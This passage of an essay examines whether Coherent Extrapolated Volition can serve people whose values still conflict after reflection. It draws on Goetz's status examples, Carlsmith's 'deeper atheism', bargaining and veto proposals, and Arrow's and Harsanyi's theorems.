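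Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought the whole discussion was at the wrong level. He distinguished "verbalized preference", the wants people can put into words, from "formal preference", which covers every possible arrangement of matter, including those nobody has imagined. He considered verbalized preference only a rough observation of formal preference, much as a textbook statement of Newton's laws describes the planets' motion but doesn't cause it. A Friendly AI would serve the formal preference, and Nesov thought it quite likely that the resulting world would contain no recognisable humans. Another commenter replied that what people say they want also helps to form what they want, so their formal preference probably wouldn't depart so far from it.

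Nesov may be right that two memoirs tell us very little about formal preference. If so, nobody knows much about it, including people who expect it to be free of conflict. One participant who accepted Nesov's term suspected that different people's formal preferences contradict each other just as their stated ones do.

### What Elizabeth Taylor would understand

Goetz says Elizabeth Taylor routinely made outrageous demands just to prove she was more important than other people. One commenter replied that an extrapolated Elizabeth Taylor would understand that not everyone can have high status. She and everybody else would have to settle on some solution, perhaps putting artificial people at the bottom or changing everyone's top-level goals.

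But Taylor presumably already knew that not everyone could be Elizabeth Taylor. Knowing that a prize is scarce doesn't usually stop people wanting it, and may be why they want it. Extrapolation could well persuade her to accept less than she wants rather than fight everyone else for more, but that would change her strategy, not her values. The same commenter seems to have seen this, adding that CEV would be terrible for people who have high status now, compared with an AI that didn't treat everyone equally. That would be true only if they still wanted high status after extrapolation.

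A star who is secretly ashamed of getting the chef out of bed might disown the wish, as Fred would disown his hatred of Steve, but one who is proud of it would not. Goetz was willing to agree that people who want status for its own sake may have fallen into a bad habit, but he asked how an AI that treats some top-level goals as mistakes would tell them from the real ones. Asking the person after reflection is a fair answer, and better than any Goetz offered, but it means we can't say in advance that the wish for status will go away.

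Careful reflection could even lead two people who started with the same values to different ones. A reader called Marcello pointed out in 2008 that the mood people are in when they hear an argument, or the order in which they hear several, may determine which arguments they come to trust.

### Goetz's examples of 2012

In 2012 Goetz gathered his objections to the Singularity Institute's plans into another post. He repeated that all mutually satisfiable values have more in common with one another than with any that are not, and added new examples unrelated to rank. He claimed that most people alive think women should not have full rights and homosexuals should be killed or at least severely persecuted. He insisted that these attitudes are values in their own right and that learning more would not change them. In his view, people who oppose gay marriage simply value not allowing it, and have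 not calculated that it will do harm in the long run.

Goetz gives no figures for what most people think, and several readers doubted that such attitudes are as basic as he supposed. One pointed out that many people oppose gay marriage because they believe a god forbids it, and that if no such god exists, an AI extrapolating their wishes should take this into account. This reply works for believers who would change their minds if they lost their faith, but not for people whose disgust came before their religious reasons. Neither Goetz nor his critics could tell how many people are in the latter group.

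Goetz's earlier post contains some evidence against him. He called the growth of tolerance the most noticeable change in human values in history and concluded that tolerance is the least constant of them, which implies that intolerance isn't very constant either. But he attributed the change to better weapons, which made quarrels more destructive, rather than to better arguments, so it doesn't follow that reflection would have the same effect.

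These examples are nevertheless harder for CEV than the film stars. A car collector doesn't care what goes on in the nightclub, but someone who wants gay people punished cares how other people live, and so do the people he wants to punish. Here the difference between their values causes the conflict, and they can't avoid it by staying apart.

### Small differences and extreme power

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reached a conclusion close to Goetz's without relying on status. He began with Yudkowsky's belief that value is fragile, so that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal would make the future almost worthless. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future without boredom, in which people repeat a single perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith remarked that some of his friends would be quite happy with that future. He asked why small differences in values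 should be so dangerous between humans and AIs but harmless between humans.

Part of Carlsmith's case comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander thinks moral theories similarly agree on ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. He compares them to the train lines around San Francisco, which share the same stops from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Carlsmith's example is two kinds of utilitarian, one who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible. They agree about most ordinary cases, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with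 bliss and the second would empty it.

Many people hope that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The "deeper atheist" of his title does not trust anyone else with the future, or even his own later self, who might change his mind after reading a book. Carlsmith does not go that far. He thinks a great many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would.

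One reader objected that if strangers with different values were so dangerous, we should be alarmed whenever the population grows. Another replied that Carlsmith was talking about extremes, and that in ordinary life people's concerns overlap a great deal. Almost nobody, for example, wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. I think both are right about ordinary life, but Carlsmith's worry applies to CEV because CEV is a plan for an AI with extraordinary power.

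Readers were still arguing about the essay two years later. One thought Yudkowsky was wrong that humans are similar enough to reach the same morality after ideal reflection. Another took him to mean only that humans would end up in a relatively small region of the space of possible goals. This second reader doubted that even a psychopath would want paperclips on reflection. But he didn't expect to enjoy the psychopath's ideal world, and thought it plausible that he himself wouldn't exist in it. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* flatly denied that all human values converge on one point on reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is less pessimistic, but it also argues that a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement and some kind of trade than from everyone converging on the right moral view.

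The most hopeful reply to Carlsmith was that people's values may refer to one another. If part of what I want is for you to get what you want, our values needn't diverge even at the extremes, because mine will change with yours. This describes well how parents feel about their children and, to a lesser degree, how most people feel about most others. A status-seeker's values also refer to other people, but she gets what she wants only if they don't get what they want.

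## Acting for people whose values still conflict

Suppose everybody has reflected, and some people still want to be above the rest. An AI built to Yudkowsky's plan would not choose between the two groups. In a remark on the word "coherent", preserved on LessWrong, he says that where reflection could reach several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". In 2004, people kept asking Yudkowsky how the AI would force their volitions to cohere, and he answered that it wouldn't. Perhaps humanity doesn't want anything coherent, in which case the AI should fail safely and visibly.

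He did allow the programmers a short search before they gave up, but they could only vary how far the AI extrapolates people and try its steps in two orders. He hoped for agreement because some wishes add up while others cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, whereas the hatred between two hostile nations pulls in opposite directions.

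Wishes for rank cancel out too. Anna wants to be first, but Boris and Clara each want her not to be. The AI would leave their ranking alone and act on the wishes all three share, such as not starving. This answers Goetz fairly well, provided that people agree on enough other things.

### How much people would have to agree on

In a later argument about CEV on LessWrong, one participant separated a strong claim from a weak one. Write V(p) for the set of things that person p would want after extrapolation. The strong claim is that V(p) is the same for every living person. The weak claim is only that the sets overlap:

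V(p₁) ∩ V(p₂) ∩ … ∩ V(pₙ) ≠ ∅

If even one person still wants to rank above everyone else after reflection, the strong claim is false, because other people don't want her to. The weak claim can still be true, since she may want many other things that everybody wants.

A sceptic in the same argument was willing to accept the weak claim but thought it useless. He said that people might one day agree on a very few things, but that an AI restricted to those would do almost nothing, so its builders would rather run it on their own values. Another sceptic denied that all humans would share even one value, however well informed they were, because psychopaths would still be psychopaths.

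Taken literally, this objection is hard to answer, because even not being turned into paperclips might fail to get everyone's agreement. If one person in a million would reject an outcome on reflection, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would reject it, and it would not be part of the overlap.

CEV can act without unanimity. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to weigh how many people want something, how strongly they want it and how clear they are about it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Arbital applies this to hurting animals. Most people would presumably get little out of it once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

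Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI than to make it act. In his example, our distant future selves would very probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The same rule hinders status-seekers, because a woman who wants to be the most admired person in the world needs the AI to bring about one very specific future, and everyone else's objections would be enough to block it.

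Somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough. If the AI requires too much, a small minority who believe that death is good for people could stop it from making anyone immortal. If it requires too little, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent for fun. The sceptic who raised these cases pointed out that CEV can't set the threshold, because it can't run without one.

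An AI that does nothing when people disagree isn't neutral either. Another participant observed that by staying out of a conflict between a minority and its persecutors, an AI favors the minority if the minority can defend itself today, and the persecutors if it can't.

### A share of the universe each

One of Goetz's commenters thought an AI could obviously at least divide the universe into equal parts, arrange each part to suit one person, and let the parts trade with one another. The commenter said this would be a great improvement on the present even if people had hardly any values in common.

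For many wants it would be. If 8 billion people share 100 billion galaxies, everyone gets a dozen. A man who loves antique cars will lose interest in them long before he uses up his galaxies, and he doesn't need anyone else's permission to enjoy them.

A status-seeker does much less well with a part of the universe to herself, because she wants to outrank particular people who now live in their own parts. She could offer them some of her galaxies to come and admire her, and those who don't care about rank might accept. But other status-seekers will want the same from her, and no trade can put each of two people above the other.

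Equal shares also fail people who care how others live. The man who wants gay people punished wants them punished everywhere, not only in his own dozen galaxies. Another commenter suggested that the division could also leave an altruist worse off if selfish people greatly outnumbered altruists. For example, if one owner uses his share to create conscious beings and torture them, owning a different share won't console an altruist. The proposal's author doubted that people's considered values differ so extremely, but we can't rule out such differences when asking what to do if values still conflict. A commenter on the Arbital article said more generally that many people have preferences about the world as well as their own lives, and that these preferences almost inevitably compete.

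Yudkowsky had considered giving everyone their own wish and rejected it as a starting point. Humanity can begin with a collective decision and later choose to give individuals their own domains, but if it begins with separate domains, nobody can revise the rules about their boundaries without overriding somebody. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right at the first attempt. They would also have to decide who counts as an individual. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human being, and an AI that extrapolated the baby's volition alone might turn the baby into something else.

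### Keeping people's places, or buying them

Another proposal in Goetz's thread addressed a political problem. People who have high status now may be able to stop a project that threatens it, so the AI might need their cooperation. To win it, the AI could satisfy everyone's non-positional goals as fully as possible and preserve the existing ranking where goals are positional.

Suppose, for example, that Anna, Boris and Clara rank one another by fame, in that order. Each scores their own situation as their goods plus five times their rank points, which are again 2, 1 and 0. Each now has 1 unit of goods, so their totals are 11, 6 and 1. The AI raises everyone's goods to 10 and leaves their fame unchanged.

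| | Today | More goods, same ranks | More goods, three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 11 | 20 | 15 |
| Boris | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Clara | 1 | 10 | 15 |

With the ranks unchanged, all three gain 9. Clara is still last, but she has gained almost as much as the 10 she would have gained by rising from last place to first in the old world. If the AI could raise everyone's goods to 12, she would be better off in last place than Anna used to be in first.

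This does nothing for a person who values only rank. If Clara is such a person, her total stays at 0 however many goods she gets. But the AI fails her only because it promised to keep the ranking unchanged. Suppose instead that it gives everyone 10 units of goods and also makes Clara the most famous, with Anna second and Boris last. Anna now has 15 instead of 11, Boris has 10 instead of 6, and Clara has the first place she wanted. Anna and Boris have in effect traded their places for goods, and all three prefer the result.

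An AI can therefore satisfy a few people who care only about rank, as long as enough other people would rather have something else. If all three care only about rank, there is nobody to buy a place from, and Goetz is right that the AI can't help one without hurting another. (Fame may also be worth less to Clara if she knows that the AI arranged it.)

Another commenter suggested aiming only for a world that everybody, including the losers, would prefer to this one. This works in more cases than preserving the ranking, because it allows people to change places if they are willing. But it often leaves the original dispute unsettled. In the table, everyone prefers both of the richer worlds to today's, but Anna would choose the one in which she keeps her rank, Clara would choose the tie, and Boris doesn't mind.

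It also gives a veto to anyone who is satisfied with things as they are. If Anna cares only about rank, she will refuse every world in which she isn't first. A slave-owner in 1800 could have blocked abolition unless somebody paid him enough. Persecutors who now have power over the people they despise could also demand compensation for giving it up, or refuse any offer.

Preserving the ranking doesn't solve this problem either, because the persecutor's wish isn't about rank, and the AI can't fully satisfy both his wish and his victims'. One reader predicted a related difficulty, that a very large number of people would want to punish a dictator who had killed their families. An AI that let him keep his position for the sake of peace would have to explain its decision to them.

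### Who counts, and where the bargaining starts

If an AI created servants to fill the lowest places, those servants would have no say in the decision, because CEV extrapolates the volition of only the people who exist when it starts.

Yudkowsky worried about something very similar. Suppose only 20 per cent of people are nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them, because the rule would not hurt the selfish majority. In Arbital's version, most people would happily allow artificial beings to be owned as slaves, so long as they were among the owners. If people want somebody to look down on, this would be an easy way to give all of them that.

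In 2004 he called such an outcome "a real possibility" but refused to guard against it by writing a list of rights into the plan. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He preferred to consider a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the outcome and could only accept or reject it.

The Arbital article proposes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone, then checks whether the extrapolated contributors to the project would find the result too horrible to allow. If they would, it tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. The extrapolated contributors then vote yes or no again, and if they still object, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky thinks the people left out could hardly complain, since they would have done the same to others. This safeguard would exclude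 a would-be slave-owner's desire to own people, but perhaps not the desire of a film star who only wants the best table.

Others would rather start with people who are more likely to agree. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes extrapolating a small, distinguished group, such as the winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize. Such people have fewer directly conflicting goals, so the AI is more likely to find something they all want. The essay treats the exclusion of everyone else as trivial beside the amount of joy and suffering at stake. One reader replied that there was no reason to think great scientists were especially moral, and that CEV already extrapolates what people would want if they were smarter. If Goetz is right about rank, prizewinners probably care about it too.

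A selected group might well agree more, but everyone outside it would have a good reason to oppose the project. A participant in another discussion noticed a problem with defending a small group by saying that its members would respect everybody else's wishes anyway. If its defenders expected much the same result from the small group as from everyone, they would have no reason to think the small group safer.

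An AI could instead act on a bargain among people's extrapolated volitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, in which each theory gets limited influence, most of which can go toward the decisions that matter most under that theory. Arbital applies the idea to CEV. Someone who cared greatly about animals could use their influence to protect them and let others decide about architecture.

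The result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of Bostrom's original version, in which failure means that one participant, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of the participants sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's rule would be good. For everyone else, the expected value of the lottery is

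0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator, and adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

Goetz's film stars want other people to rank below them, not to be in hell, so they would have much less to threaten anyone with. Bargaining from today's world would also remove the threat of a random dictator. But if every participant has a veto, someone who hates to see others do well can still block every improvement.

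### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have known since the middle of the last century that combining people's preferences is difficult, and it is tempting to see Goetz's argument as an example of their results. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules for turning several people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

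- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Wishes for rank easily produce this kind of trouble. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara each care only about their own place, and let ABC mean that Anna is first, Boris second and Clara third. Anna and Boris both prefer ABC to CAB. Anna and Clara both prefer CAB to BCA. Boris and Clara both prefer BCA to ABC. Whichever of these orders the AI chooses, two of the three people would vote to replace it with another, so majority voting would never settle on one.

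But Goetz's point doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. Three people's votes can form a cycle over pizza toppings, which have nothing to do with rank. If all three instead wanted the top rank, a perfect voting rule could determine who should get it, but it couldn't give it to all of them. CEV also isn't directly subject to the theorem, because it takes into account how strongly people want things, and the theorem covers rules that use only the order of their preferences.

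John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 does use strength of preference. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences about risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the overall preferences do too. He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two prospects, the overall preferences are indifferent between them. It follows that the overall utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

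W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights, which set how much each person counts. If Anna, Boris and Clara count equally and have the values in the table, W is three times the goods each person has, plus 15. The 15 is the same in every ranking, so the AI should produce more goods and ignore rank. If some of them care about rank more than others, the AI should give the highest place to whoever wants it most. With rank points worth 8 to Anna, 5 to Boris and 1 to Clara, the order ABC adds 21 to W, and CBA adds 7.

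Goetz's argument doesn't depend on Harsanyi's theorem either, and the theorem is slightly awkward for him because it gives an AI a way to act for people with conflicting values, once somebody has chosen the weights. It doesn't guarantee that everyone will like the result. Goetz had argued against such compromises in his previous post, saying that averaging value systems is worse than choosing one.

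Even agents with very strange values can often do better by compromising. One commenter on LessWrong noted that an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples could agree to build a third that makes both. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has nothing to offer one that wants as few as possible. Two people who care only about outranking each other are in the same position, though Goetz admitted that no real person's values are purely of that kind.
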